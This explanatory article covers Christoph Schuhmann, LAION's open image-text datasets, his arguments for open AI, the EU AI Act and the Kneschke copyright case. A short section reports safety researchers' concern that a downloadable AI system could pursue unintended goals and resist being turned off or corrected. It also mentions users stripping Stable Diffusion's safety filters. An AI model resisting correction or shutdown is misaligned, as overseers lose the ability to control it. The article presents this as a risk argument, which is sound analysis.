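# Christoph Schuhmann's public interviews and stated views on open AI

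## Who Christoph Schuhmann is, what LAION built, and where he has spoken

Christoph Schuhmann teaches physics and computer science at a high school in Hamburg and co-founded LAION, the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network. LAION is a German non-profit association with a large online community. It publishes AI datasets and models that anyone may download. Its best-known release, LAION-5B (2022), lists the web addresses of 5.85 billion images, each with a text description. Programs that turn a written request into a picture are trained on such examples, and until then the companies that owned collections of this size had kept them private. Stable Diffusion, a free image generator released in 2022, was trained on parts of LAION-5B. Google used the smaller predecessor, LAION-400M, for its own generator, Imagen.

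That success brought attention to the views of Schuhmann, a schoolteacher, on AI policy. In a series of interviews, he argued that AI models, code and training data should be open to everyone, because he feared that a few companies or governments would otherwise control them. Critics raised concerns about misuse, copyright, privacy and illegal images. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after researchers found that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material.

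### An unpaid organizer

LAION's *Team* page lists Schuhmann as organizational lead and founder. The scientific lead is Jenia Jitsev, who runs a machine-learning laboratory at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. Schuhmann's earlier public work was in reform education. He produced *Schools of Trust*, a crowdfunded documentary about schools without grades or a set curriculum, and then made tutorials on how to start such a school. He told devmio, a platform for software developers, that this work had taught him how to set up a grassroots non-profit. In the same interview, published as MLcon's *AI as a Superpower* (2023), he said that LAION does not pay him.

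Bloomberg's *A High School Teacher's Free Image Database Powers AI Unicorns* (2023), a feature that Gulf News reprinted in full, reports that Schuhmann refused offers from many kinds of companies because he wanted LAION "to stay independent". The report of these offers relies on his word. There is other evidence for his teaching job, which he still held while Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, was seeking a valuation of $4 billion. Later that year, in *The Rise and Fall… and RISE Of Sam Altman Has GRAVE Implications*, an episode of Altitude Accelerator's podcast Tech Uncensored, he described himself as a tenured teacher with enough money who gives 90 percent of his free time to LAION.

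Schuhmann did technical work as well as organizing. *LAION-5B*, Beaumont's (2022) announcement of the dataset, credits him with leading the project and building the first working versions of most of its components, including the main filter and the detectors for watermarks and unsafe images. Others made those prototypes run on billions of images. Richard Vencu designed the system, and Romain Beaumont, who wrote the announcement, built and ran the software that prepared the final dataset.

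### From a test script to 413 million pairs

Schuhmann gave the fullest account of LAION's beginnings to devmio. In January 2021 OpenAI presented DALL-E, a model that generated pictures from written descriptions. He was "totally shocked by how good it was", and asked on several Discord servers what an open copy would need. The programmer Philip Wang had already written an open-source version of DALL-E's code, and a few people had trained it on small datasets, but they did not have enough data.

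Schuhmann suggested Common Crawl, a US non-profit that regularly copies the code of billions of web pages and gives the archive away. Many pages include alt text, a short description of an image that screen readers speak aloud for people who cannot see it, and which can also serve as a caption. He proposed a trial on one gigabyte and wrote a script that extracted images with their alt text, then used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match, to check which pairs fitted. Two more skilled programmers began an efficient version but left it unfinished because they were busy with GPT-J, an open language model.

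In the spring of 2021, Schuhmann wrote "a huge spaghetti code" himself in Google Colab. Colab runs programs on Google's computers from a browser and is free within limits. A volunteer who turned out to be 15 wrote a tracker, a server that gave each Colab notebook one gigabyte to process and collected the results. They stored the output on Google Drive, which Schuhmann called a disaster and also the easiest thing to set up quickly. With recruits and extra accounts, they kept about 50 notebooks running around the clock.

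Within a few weeks they had 3 million pairs, about the size of Google's Conceptual Captions dataset. People on the server began to offer spare hardware, including 50 small virtual machines from somebody's workplace and a graphics card from somebody's home. After three months they had 413 million pairs. Schuhmann (2021) announced the dataset in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, dated 20 August 2021, and warned that the data was uncurated and unfit for "any real-world production or application".

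Schuhmann recalled that Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, offered support in less than an hour. He then said on the server that $5,000 would probably buy a billion pairs. A member who later became chief engineer of Midjourney, an image-generation company, paid the money. Schuhmann proposed a formal association only after that, when the group had, as he remembered it, about 100 people who knew one another by their aliases.

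This is Schuhmann's own recollection, given up to two years later. The date of the 2021 post is consistent with it. The Bloomberg feature gives the same milestones, but Schuhmann was presumably its source for them too, so it adds little independent support.

### How LAION makes an image-text pair

LAION-5B followed on 31 March 2022. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, the scientific paper on the dataset, describe the process closely enough to follow a single image through it:

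1. A program reads Common Crawl's records and picks out every image that has alt text. It notes the image's web address and the text, and sorts the text into English, another language, or no language it can identify. The last group holds many names of products and places.
2. One of about 300 cheap rented computers takes a batch of 10,000 addresses and downloads the images from the sites that host them, which takes 10 to 15 minutes. The addresses in a batch come from all over the collection, so that no single website receives a flood of requests.
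3. Simple filters drop texts under five characters, images under 5 kilobytes, suspiciously large files and duplicates.
4. CLIP converts the image into a list of numbers, *u*, and the text into another list of the same length, *v*. The program computes their cosine similarity, (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖), which is higher the more closely the two lists point in the same direction. An English pair needs at least 0.28. Other pairs need 0.26, measured with a multilingual version of CLIP.
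5. If the pair passes, its address, text, image dimensions and score go into a table. The picture itself does not. LAION later added two estimates to each row: the probability that the image has a watermark and the probability that it is unsafe to view.

The fourth step removed the most candidates, around 90 percent of some 50 billion. At the stated speed, 300 machines need roughly four to six months to download that many images. The filtered dataset had 2.32 billion pairs in English, 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages and 1.27 billion in no clear language. The English part alone was more than 20 times larger than any other public dataset of its kind.

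LAION-5B lists links to images, so anyone who wants to train a model on it has to download the pictures again from those addresses. LAION made that easy with a free tool, and Beaumont reports that ten machines downloaded the whole set in a week. Anyone who can pay for the storage can therefore build the image collection in about the same time.

The method was cheap because people inspected only sample results to choose the cut-off scores, and software did the rest. A CLIP score measures whether a text fits a picture, but not whether the picture is lawful or private, so LAION relied on separate automatic filters and tags for those problems. OpenAI had released the CLIP model but never the 400 million image-text pairs it had trained the model on, so the contents of LAION's open dataset depended partly on a closed one.

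Schuhmann and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on LAION-400M matched or came close to OpenAI's originals across a range of image-recognition tests. The computing power came from JUWELS at Jülich, which Helmholtz's *Artificial intelligence for all* (2023) describes as Germany's most powerful machine for deep learning. Schuhmann and colleagues nevertheless called LAION-5B unfinished and strongly recommended using it only for academic research.

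### LAION-Aesthetics and Stable Diffusion

Most images on the web are small, and many are dull. By Beaumont's count, only about a fifth of the English-language images are larger than 512 pixels on both sides. Schuhmann wanted a way to find the attractive ones without having to look through 2 billion images.

His answer was a small model that predicts how a person would rate an image, from 1 to 10, when asked how much they like it. The model uses the list of numbers that CLIP has computed from the image rather than the image itself, which makes it fast enough to run over the entire English part of LAION-5B. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-AESTHETICS*, says the second version used 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images, 15,000 ratings of logos, and the ratings of 250,000 photographs from the website dpchallenge.com. He then made subsets of the dataset with different minimum scores. About 1.2 billion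 pairs scored at least 4.5, 600 million scored at least 5, and 12 million scored at least 6.

A research group led by Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser trained the first version of Stable Diffusion on the 600 million images. Part of what it learned to draw therefore depended on the tastes of amateur photographers, early users of AI art programs and a few LAION volunteers. The volunteers had tested more complex models that predicted the ratings slightly better, but chose a simple linear one because its top-ranked images looked best in their "subjective view".

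In the devmio interview, Schuhmann called the model a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, which seems to contradict the post. Both descriptions can be correct if the network had several layers with no non-linear function between them, because such a network computes a linear function. Where the two differ, the written post is more reliable.

When devmio asked Schuhmann whether Stable Diffusion was LAION's model, he said no, but that LAION's data had made it easier to develop. The two projects overlap a little, since LAION lists Rombach among its members.

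### A mailbox and borrowed supercomputers

Schuhmann describes LAION as a community of people, from high-school students to professors, who share a dream "without hierarchy". He told Tech Uncensored that the Discord server had more than 20,000 members on paper, of whom perhaps 100 to 200 contributed regularly. Falling Walls' *LAION* (2023), a science prize listing, cites more than 25,000 enthusiasts but doesn't show how many of them do the work. He said the association itself was just a mailbox and a small bank account, and he had told devmio that it "doesn't actually do anything".

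A LAION project starts when someone has an idea, looks for helpers on Discord and builds a first version. Another member may have access to computers through a university post or a supercomputer grant, and the project runs on those without the applications a university would require. Together with Mila, a research institute in Montreal, LAION obtained 6 million hours of processor time on the American supercomputer Summit.

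"Without hierarchy" accurately describes joining LAION, but is less accurate about access to scarce resources. Schuhmann told devmio that a core team approved the members who could use Stability AI's idle processors. The mailbox image needs a similar correction, because LAION had almost no money but could use some of the largest computers in the world through its members' employers and friendly companies.

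The arrangement continued in 2026, when Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, including Schuhmann, released 1.3 billion video URLs in *LAION Big Video Dataset*, again taken from Common Crawl.

### The interviews

Schuhmann discussed his views in five interviews published in 2023. Three were with devmio, Bloomberg and Tech Uncensored. He also spoke to Alan Chan, an AI researcher at Mila, for Trazzi's podcast *The Inside View*. The fifth interview is Smith's (2023) *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’*, for Sifted, a news site about European start-ups.

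| Date | Interviewer | Format | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released between about April and July 2023; probably recorded around December 2022 | Alan Chan, for Trazzi | Video podcast with transcript | Misuse, regulation, existential risk |
| 24 April 2023 | Reporters for Bloomberg | Feature article | LAION's origins and the sources of its data |
| 26 April 2023 | Smith, for Sifted | Short written interview | A publicly funded AI supercomputer |
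| 21 June 2023, held some months earlier | devmio, published by MLcon | Questions and answers in full | LAION's history, open source, law |
| Late November 2023 | Hessie Jones, for Altitude Accelerator | Podcast with rough transcript | The leadership crisis at OpenAI, centralization |

Two of these interviews are hard to date exactly. Trazzi's episode list gives no date for the conversation with Chan, but places it between an episode whose notes mention AutoGPT, a program from the spring of 2023, and one that refers to July. The list also links the conversation to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that had last met in December 2022. If Chan recorded it there, Schuhmann was speaking before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The devmio interview also took place before it was published. In it, Schuhmann discusses ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, and according to an editor's note,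 LAION started its petition for a public AI research centre after the interview.

The devmio interview is the best record of his words among the written interviews, with long, connected answers. It is probably a translation, because its link to the European Union's page on AI law leads to the German version. Its reasoning therefore deserves more weight than its exact wording.

Bloomberg mixes quotation with the reporters' own summary. The much-disputed statement that anything freely available online is "fair game" appears in the article without quotation marks, so it is the reporters' account of Schuhmann's position. Smith's article also mixes the two, on a smaller scale. Its quotations are short, one opens with words supplied in brackets, and the price of the supercomputer, $1 billion to $5 billion, appears only in paraphrase.

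The Tech Uncensored transcript is the longest statement of his outlook but the least reliable text. It mistranscribes OpenAI as "open my eye", LAION as "Lyon", and "doomers" (people who expect AI to end in catastrophe) as "tumors". The remark about the mailbox appears as "a mailbox in a small bank account". Readers can nearly always work out what he meant, but a quotation from the transcript may not match what he said. Jones also agreed with him for most of the conversation, so the episode is better evidence of what he believes than of how he answers objections.

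Schuhmann's undated slides, *Democratizing AI through community organizing*, present his case in his own abbreviated phrases rather than other people's wording. In them he contrasts a "grim" view of human nature with a "positive" one, as he does in the interviews with Smith and Jones. He also asks the European Union for a supercomputer with 100,000 processors at about $5 billion, the top of the range Smith reported.

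## His case for open AI and the objections about misuse and control

Schuhmann makes much the same argument in every interview. Set out as premises, it runs like this:

1. Advanced AI is a general ability to solve problems, so having it is like having a superpower.
2. If a few companies or governments own it, they can withhold it or bend it to their own interests.
3. Most people are decent.
4. If everyone has it, the decent majority can contain the harmful few.

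Schuhmann concludes that AI should be open to everyone. Many of his critics could accept the rest of his argument but not the claim that decent people with the same tools can contain people who would do harm. He usually defends that claim by repeating that most people are decent, which does not show that they can contain the others.

### Superpowers and the few who own them

In the MLcon interview, Schuhmann replaces "AI" with "superpowers" in the claim that AI should be open source, and asks the reader to imagine that only OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, perhaps the American and Chinese governments and five other companies have superpowers. His slides similarly define intelligence as the ability to solve problems and ask the audience to picture a future in which large companies and nation states mostly control that ability.

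The swap turns a question about software licences into one about power, which is fair. But it makes both the benefits and the dangers of open AI seem greater, and someone who would not want every stranger to have superpowers will reach the opposite conclusion to Schuhmann's. He more or less concedes this, since he says the choice depends on how one sees other people.

He says companies that own AI systems could cut a user off, refuse a task as unethical, or block somebody whose request competes with a Microsoft product. On Altitude Accelerator's podcast he described a less obvious danger, an assistant that makes its user a kinder person while steering them towards Amazon products. He wants assistants that run on their owner's hardware and follow their owner's values, and thinks this should be a human right. Such an assistant would also obey an owner who commits fraud. He thinks the companies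 are doing what makes sense for them and does not accuse them of malice. He blames citizens for not pushing governments to offer an alternative.

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. About 700 employees threatened to resign, and Altman was back within five days. Schuhmann said the board had lost any real say once OpenAI agreed to share its research results with Microsoft, because everyone could move there. That is a good reason to distrust a company's promise to restrain itself. Many safety critics would agree, and would conclude that governments should restrain companies instead.

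The monopoly Schuhmann feared has only partly arrived. Slides from the University of Cologne (2025) describe open models as slightly behind proprietary ones and possibly catching up. As of December 2026, the best models with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones, so a user whom OpenAI cuts off can switch to one of them. Most of these models are not open source in his sense because their makers don't release the training data. Rich companies still train the models, and everyone else depends on their willingness to keep publishing them.

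Wide access also differs from democratic control. On Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP in 2023, Elizabeth Seger, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, distinguished wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, a wider spread of its profits, and wider participation in decisions about it. Publishing a model helps more people develop AI, but it can conflict with democratic decisions, because voters or their representatives might judge a particular model too dangerous to publish.

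Schuhmann told Smith that he could not decide alone how to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, and that there had to be "a democratic process". This is in tension with his case for open AI, because whoever publishes a powerful model's weights makes that decision for everybody else, and nobody can reverse it.

### The decent majority

Schuhmann told MLcon that a person with a very dark view of the world might expect 10, 20 or 30 percent of people to do terrible things with superpowers. He thinks most people just want to live their lives and are neither angels nor villains. When Smith asked whether his plan resembled fighting gun violence with more guns, he answered that AI is "more like a magic wand", whereas a weapon exists to cause damage.

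Schuhmann said on Altitude Accelerator's podcast that his critics call him naive, naming "doomers", safety people and effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. He replied that the disagreement comes down to core beliefs about human nature. In his view, people who think the world is dangerous put avoiding mistakes first and end up wanting control, while people who think others are "kind of decent" want everyone to become capable and resilient so that they can deal with risks nobody can foresee yet.

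That answer reflects the beliefs that most people mean well and that most mistakes leave a chance to learn from them. The second belief depends on the technology and has little to do with human nature. A critic who thinks as warmly of people as Schuhmann does can still believe that some mistakes with AI would be too large to recover from.

Suppose *n* people use a technology, a share *p* of them each attempt serious harm once, defenders stop a share *d* of the attempts, and each success does harm *h*. The total harm is then roughly *n* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *h*. Schuhmann is optimistic that *p* is small. But among a billion users, even one in 100,000 comes to 10,000 people, so the total still depends heavily on *d* and *h*. He expects *d* to rise when everyone has the same powers. Critics reply that attack is sometimes far easier than defence. One person could release a dangerous pathogen,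 while protection takes vaccines, factories and months of work.

His best precedent is the alarm over computer viruses in the 1990s. He told Smith that viruses have not overwhelmed the internet, because most users have an interest in keeping it safe. That is true, but software companies also helped by sending patches to their customers' machines when they found security flaws. A developer who finds a dangerous ability in a published model cannot patch the copies that thousands of people already hold, and anyone with a copy can try to remove its safeguards.

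Image generators provided an early test of Schuhmann's containment argument. *Navigating the Open-Source AI Landscape* reports that users can easily remove Stable Diffusion's safety filters and that misuse includes virtually undressing people. The episode notes for TWIML AI's *Assessing the Risks of Open AI Models with Sayash Kapoor*, an interview with a Princeton researcher, describe nonconsensual intimate images made with open models as a growing problem. The argument clearly fails here because having an image generator doesn't protect a victim, even though most people who have one may well be decent.

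The evidence on larger dangers, such as help with biological weapons, is harder to interpret. Kapoor and his co-authors argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. This is a sensible test, and it protects open developers from blame for dangers that existed anyway. But marginal risk can change with each generation of models, so a reassuring result for one generation is weak evidence about the next.

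Schuhmann wants governments to deal with misuse mostly through existing law. He recalled a lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google to warn about AI, proposed that people who pass off generated content as real should be punished as severely as counterfeiters. Schuhmann objected that teenagers would do this all the time, and that catching them would require a surveillance police for the internet. He thinks a prank call in a fake voice should not lead to prison, and that fraud should carry the same penalty with or without AI. He is right about the teenagers, but his argument about surveillance is weaker, since countries punish counterfeiting without watching every printer. Punishment after the fact also does little about harms that are very large or hard to trace.

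### Systems that nobody controls

Many safety researchers worry more about AI systems that pursue unintended goals and resist correction than about malicious users. Well-meaning users don't solve that problem, because such a system could act against the wishes of the person running it. *Navigating the Open-Source AI Landscape* raises the question of how anyone could contain a superintelligent system that is free to download if nobody knows how to stop one that resists being turned off.

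Schuhmann discussed existential risk with Alan Chan as part of a challenge at the NeurIPS conference to argue against the view that the risk exceeds 10 percent. Trazzi's outline of the episode places the subject last, half an hour in, under a heading that doesn't indicate Schuhmann's position. Earlier headings include "Most People Use Technology To Do Good Things", a claim that regulating generative models won't lead anywhere, advice to deploy carefully and double-check instead of slowing down, and a call for people to be honest and "face the tsunami".

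He told Smith that he worried less about an AI "breaking out" than about workplace disruption and inequality between those who own powerful AI and those who don't. He did expect AI that could "puppeteer" humanoid robots within a decade, so he was not dismissing physical danger. He proposed giving citizens, researchers and companies the means to keep pace. That works if their own AI does what they want, but if nobody can yet guarantee this, giving everyone a powerful system multiplies the risk.

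### Leaks, outside experts, pauses and a cure for cancer

Schuhmann has several further arguments, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

Schuhmann told MLcon that if only a few large laboratories had image generators, they would perfect them in secret until somebody leaked or copied them. Society would then be unprepared for the finished technology, and university researchers would have had no chance to find its problems. This is a good argument for publishing weak systems early, while people can still learn from them with little harm, but a much worse one for publishing the strongest. Those systems might never leak, whereas publishing them makes their spread certain and brings it forward.

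He also doubts that any company's safety team could be better than all the experts in the scientific community. LAION's *TOWARDS A TRANSPARENT AI FUTURE* (2023), a letter he signed, compares open AI to Linux, the free operating system whose flaws a worldwide community finds and fixes. The comparison holds only for finding flaws, because outside researchers learn more from a model they can open up than from one they can only question through a website. Fixing flaws is harder, for the reason already given about copies. A company or public body could also give vetted researchers full access without publishing the model.

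Some advocates of open models have also supported a pause in AI development. The group EleutherAI shares its models so that safety researchers can study their inner workings, and according to *Navigating the Open-Source AI Landscape*, its co-founders signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause.

Schuhmann opposed that pause. On Altitude Accelerator's podcast he said that China and Russia would carry on if the United States or the EU stopped, and asked whether anyone wanted them to lead. He told Smith that a legislated slowdown was "a lost battle" because companies would continue their research even if they could not release new models. Rivals could indeed carry on during a one-sided pause, but advocates of a pause usually want an agreement that binds them too, and the largest training runs need huge data centres that are difficult to hide.

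The appeal to rivalry with China also fits badly with open source, because China can download the published results too. Schuhmann seems not to mind, since he said in the same interview that China could have a public AI laboratory as well. If so, the race can't be his main reason for wanting to move fast.

His most emotional argument is that people die while waiting for AI's benefits. If AI could bring a cure for cancer three years sooner, he asked, what are the lives lost in those three years worth? In Smith's interview he weighed a cure against a "0.001% chance of causing a disaster". With those numbers, the delay is far worse. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so a three-year delay would mean up to 30 million deaths, while a 0.001 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth comes to 80,000 expected deaths. The risk would have to be roughly 0.4 percent for the expected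 deaths to be equal.

His opponents do not accept 0.001 percent. One objector on *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), LAION's openPetition page for its public AI laboratory, wrote that half of machine-learning researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe. At 10 percent, the expected loss is 800 million people, not counting future generations. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. It also supports fast AI research rather than open AI, because a closed laboratory could find the cure too, though it would then matter who could afford it.

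### A CERN for AI

LAION's main proposal appeared on 29 March 2023, a week after the call for a pause. *PETITION FOR KEEPING UP THE PROGRESS TEMPO ON AI RESEARCH* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and other willing countries build a shared facility with at least 100,000 of the best AI processors. It would be modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments fund together. Experts in machine learning and supercomputing would run the facility, overseen by democratically elected institutions. Researchers would get access to models as advanced as GPT-4 and the data behind them. Small companies could adapt the models to their own needs and keep full control of the results.

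The petition also proposes safety laboratories within the facility, an idea Schuhmann rarely stresses in interviews. They would have fixed security levels, like those of biological research, and recognized experts would handle high-risk developments there and design countermeasures. This concedes much to his critics, but the petition leaves open whether a dangerous model would be released or contained. A biological laboratory publishes papers about a dangerous virus but keeps the virus locked up, whereas Schuhmann told MLcon that everything produced on his supercomputer, including trained models and datasets, must be released under a fully open licence.

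He described to Smith a possible board of AI professors, open-source researchers and people from medium-sized businesses, elected by politicians and scientists "without years of bureaucracy". The board would quickly grant computing time to anyone who passed basic security checks. His cost estimates varied. The estimate in his slides works out at $50,000 per processor, including its share of the building and equipment. At that rate, the "billion euros" he mentioned to MLcon would buy only about a fifth of the machine in the petition.

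Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* welcomed the idea because European policy had until then focused on rules and neglected public capacity. The petition drew only 3,627 signatures on openPetition, which lists it as failed and says the organizers never handed it over. Some objectors on the site accused LAION of building on stolen art. A commenter who signed as Thomas Dietterich of Oregon supported a public computing facility but thought the petition oversold large language models, which he considered too untruthful for most uses.

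The idea of a CERN for AI got further than LAION's petition for one. *CERN for AI*, a proposal from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, quotes European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promising to pool Europe's AI resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN". In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. LAION had asked for the same number of chips, but there is no reason to think that the figure came from LAION.

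However, the gigafactories are partnerships with private companies, and the plan does not generally require users to publish what they train, which was the condition Schuhmann cared about most. Supporters of a real CERN for AI were also dissatisfied. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* criticizes the Commission and praises the way CERN brings scientists together for a time, then returns them to their home institutions with what they have learned. Pataki and Reddel, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, warn that this may be the EU's last chance to catch up.

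### The "high risk" label

When the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Schuhmann told MLcon he worried that it might class general-purpose systems like ChatGPT as high risk. If it did, anyone who trained one would have to document everything and work through long checklists, which he thought only large companies could afford. He made the same point to Bloomberg, in a feature that Gulf News reprinted as *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher's free database* (2023). He was not against all regulation, and told MLcon that he did not want facial recognition to go unregulated.

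In April 2023 he and his LAION colleagues used *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* to ask for rules in proportion to actual risk, exemptions for open-source models where appropriate, and public supercomputers. Supporters included ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers, and the German AI Association, which represents more than 400 companies. Hahn, in *Top researchers on the AI Act*, reported their warning that heavy regulation would weaken Europe's security because China, Russia and the United States would not restrict themselves to the same extent. In a second letter in September, LAION went further and asked the EU to regulate the applications of AI but not the underlying technology. One supporter of that letter was Hessie Jones, who published a sympathetic interview with Schuhmann two months later.

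The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 bases the high-risk label mainly on use, for example in hiring or credit scoring. A general-purpose model does not receive the label simply for being general, as he had feared it would. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties do not apply to developers who release a model under a free licence, with its weights and basic technical details. The Act also excludes models that exist solely for scientific research.

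LAION therefore got much of what it had asked for, although France, Germany and several companies had also pressed for lighter rules, and its influence cannot be separated from theirs. LAION had wanted the law to cover only applications, but the Act also covers models. The open-source exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

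A volunteer group with borrowed computers will seldom come near the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, but the laboratory proposed in LAION's petition, with 100,000 processors, would have reached it in about three days. This estimate assumes the best processors of 2023, each of which could perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in theory and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice.

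## Copyright and consent: may anything on the open web be collected?

The Bloomberg feature, which Gulf News reprinted, paraphrases Schuhmann as saying that anything freely available online is "fair game". His answer to MLcon was narrower. He said that an EU-wide exception to copyright lets non-profit institutions download and analyse whatever is openly available on the internet, provided that they focus on research and publish their results. They may store the material for a while but must delete it when it is no longer needed for the research. He added that LAION-5B contains only links and is "just an index", and that "it's wrong to violate copyright".

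The difference matters most for companies. "Fair game" would cover a firm that copies an illustrator's pictures to build a product that competes with those pictures. In his answer to MLcon, Schuhmann defends what LAION did but doesn't say whether Stability AI could lawfully do the same. He clearly didn't mind companies using the data, since he said in the same interview that many could benefit from LAION's datasets.

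He also conceded that the people who wrote the exception were probably thinking more of statistical analysis of the internet than of AI training data, and he asked legislators for more clarity. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer who sued LAION, later made much the same point against LAION in court.

### Consent, payment and Stability AI

Abeba Birhane, a Mozilla Foundation researcher who has studied LAION's data, told Bloomberg that her field had a tradition of assuming it didn't need to ask people, or even inform them, which she called "a sense of entitlement". Her objection would apply even if LAION had broken no law, because people who post pictures for customers or friends have not agreed to every use that software later makes possible, and they can't object to a collection they have never heard of.

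Schuhmann could reply that it was impossible to ask everyone for permission. LAION's links led to pictures from Pinterest, DeviantArt, the *Daily Mail*, the US Defense Department and many other sources, and he put the budget at perhaps $10,000 from donors. If the law had required permission for every image, only companies that already owned large collections or could afford to license them would have had this kind of data. This is a serious argument for a copyright exception, but it doesn't answer Birhane, because the difficulty of asking people doesn't justify leaving them uninformed or show that they would agree.

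Artists also object to commercial use without permission or pay. By April 2023 a group of them had sued Stability AI and Midjourney, and Getty Images had sued Stability AI, alleging that LAION had scraped 12 million of its pictures. Both suits mentioned LAION, but it was not a defendant in either. In *Stellungnahme für das öffentliche Fachgespräch des Ausschusses für Kultur und Medien*, a statement to the German parliament, the law professor de la Durantaye (2026) writes that rights holders also fear that developers will use their works to build the systems that replace them.

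Some critics go further and regard LAION as a non-profit that collected data for Stability AI to exploit. Schuhmann told MLcon that LAION was "not a satellite organisation of Stability AI", and the order of events mostly supports him. LAION had already published LAION-400M when Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, joined its Discord server. By Schuhmann's account, LAION-5B was just under 70 percent complete at the end of 2021, shortly before Mostaque made contact, although later in the interview he called it "almost finished" at that point. The volunteers thought Mostaque was a crank until about four weeks later, when they received access to processors that would normally have cost $9,000 or $10,000.

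LAION and Stability AI then grew closer. LAION's members could use idle time on Stability AI's cluster, which grew from 4,000 processors to 5,600. In May 2022 Mostaque told Schuhmann that he wanted to give computing time to Robin Rombach of Stable Diffusion, and Schuhmann sent Rombach the LAION-Aesthetics data. Stability AI also hired two of LAION's researchers.

Schuhmann says the support was unconditional, and it may well have been. Mostaque had little need to set conditions, because he wanted the dataset for his product and LAION was going to give it to everyone. The critics' complaint therefore doesn't depend on Stability AI controlling LAION. In exchange for some computing time, the company obtained a collection that it could have built itself only more slowly and at greater legal risk. Its competitors could download the same list of links, but the list is most useful to those who can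 afford the computers to train on it.

### What artists can do with an open index

Schuhmann replies to the artists that an open dataset at least lets them see what it contains. An artists' organization used LAION's open-source code to build Have I Been Trained, a search tool that shows whether a picture appears in LAION-5B. Someone who finds their picture there can look up its address and ask the website's owner to take it down. LAION also had a form for removal requests. Schuhmann contrasted LAION with OpenAI, saying that nobody outside OpenAI knew what it had used to train DALL-E 2.

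He is right that this is an advantage, since an artist can hardly challenge the use of a picture without knowing about it. But if LAION deletes a link or a website deletes an image, that only stops some future downloads. It doesn't remove the copies people have already made or change models that have already been trained. People had downloaded the dataset thousands of times by April 2023.

Taking a picture down also works much better for someone who no longer wants it online at all than for a photographer who sells through the web. The photographer only wants to stop AI developers from copying the picture, and would lose sales if buyers couldn't see it. Anyone can look up what LAION-5B contains, but companies could use it without asking, so there is no complete list of those that did. Schuhmann believed that large companies were quietly using it.

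### Kneschke's photograph

Kneschke had licensed a photograph to a stock agency, which put a watermarked preview on its website. In the second half of 2021, LAION's software downloaded the preview, tested it and added the link and the text to LAION-5B. The agency's terms of use prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke asked the Hamburg courts to bar LAION from copying the picture for training datasets.

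LAION was by then a formal association. According to the Hamburg Regional Court's judgment in LG Hamburg (2024), it held its founding meeting on 7 July 2021, six weeks before the announcement of LAION-400M, although Schuhmann remembered the association as being formed after the announcement.

The case shows why "we only keep links" is not enough of a defence, since LAION had to copy each picture to test it. Section 16 of the German Copyright Act covers copies "whether temporary or permanent", as quoted in the Federal Court of Justice press release reprinted in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). LAION admitted the download, so it needed a copyright exception.

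It first tried the one for fleeting copies that arise as a by-product of a technical process. The Regional Court rejected this, because LAION had fetched the pictures deliberately in order to analyse them and had not said how long it kept them. Two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to extract information, remained:

| | Section 44b | Section 60d |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Anyone, including companies | Research organizations with non-commercial purposes |
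| Can the rights holder refuse? | Yes, for works online by a machine-readable reservation of rights | No |
| Regional Court, 27 September 2024 | Doubtful, left open | Applies |
| Higher Regional Court, 10 December 2025 | Applies | Applies |

LAION won both times. Both courts accepted that Section 60d, the exception Schuhmann had described to MLcon, covers LAION. Kneschke argued that compiling a list of links is not research. The Regional Court replied that research includes preparatory steps towards later knowledge, and that LAION had published the result free of charge for researchers to use. In its press release, the appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, classed the work as applied research because it was methodical and others could check it.

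Stability AI's relationship with LAION was also a legal question, because an organization loses the research exception if a company has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's summary, *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the appeal judges did not consider computing power, a payment of $5,000 or members with jobs at Google and Stability AI to be decisive influence. This supports Schuhmann's denial, though Kneschke had the burden of proving the influence and failed to meet it. The finding also concerns control, whereas the artists were complaining about who profits.

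The dispute under section 44b was about whether the agency's ban, written in ordinary language, was machine-readable, as the law requires of reservations for works online. The Regional Court leaned towards accepting ordinary language. It thought it odd to let companies use the exception to build software that understands text and then excuse them from using such software to read a ban. It also suspected that LAION already had suitable technology in 2021, since its software could compare captions with pictures. That inference is weak, because matching captions to pictures, as CLIP does, is much simpler than understanding a website's terms of use.

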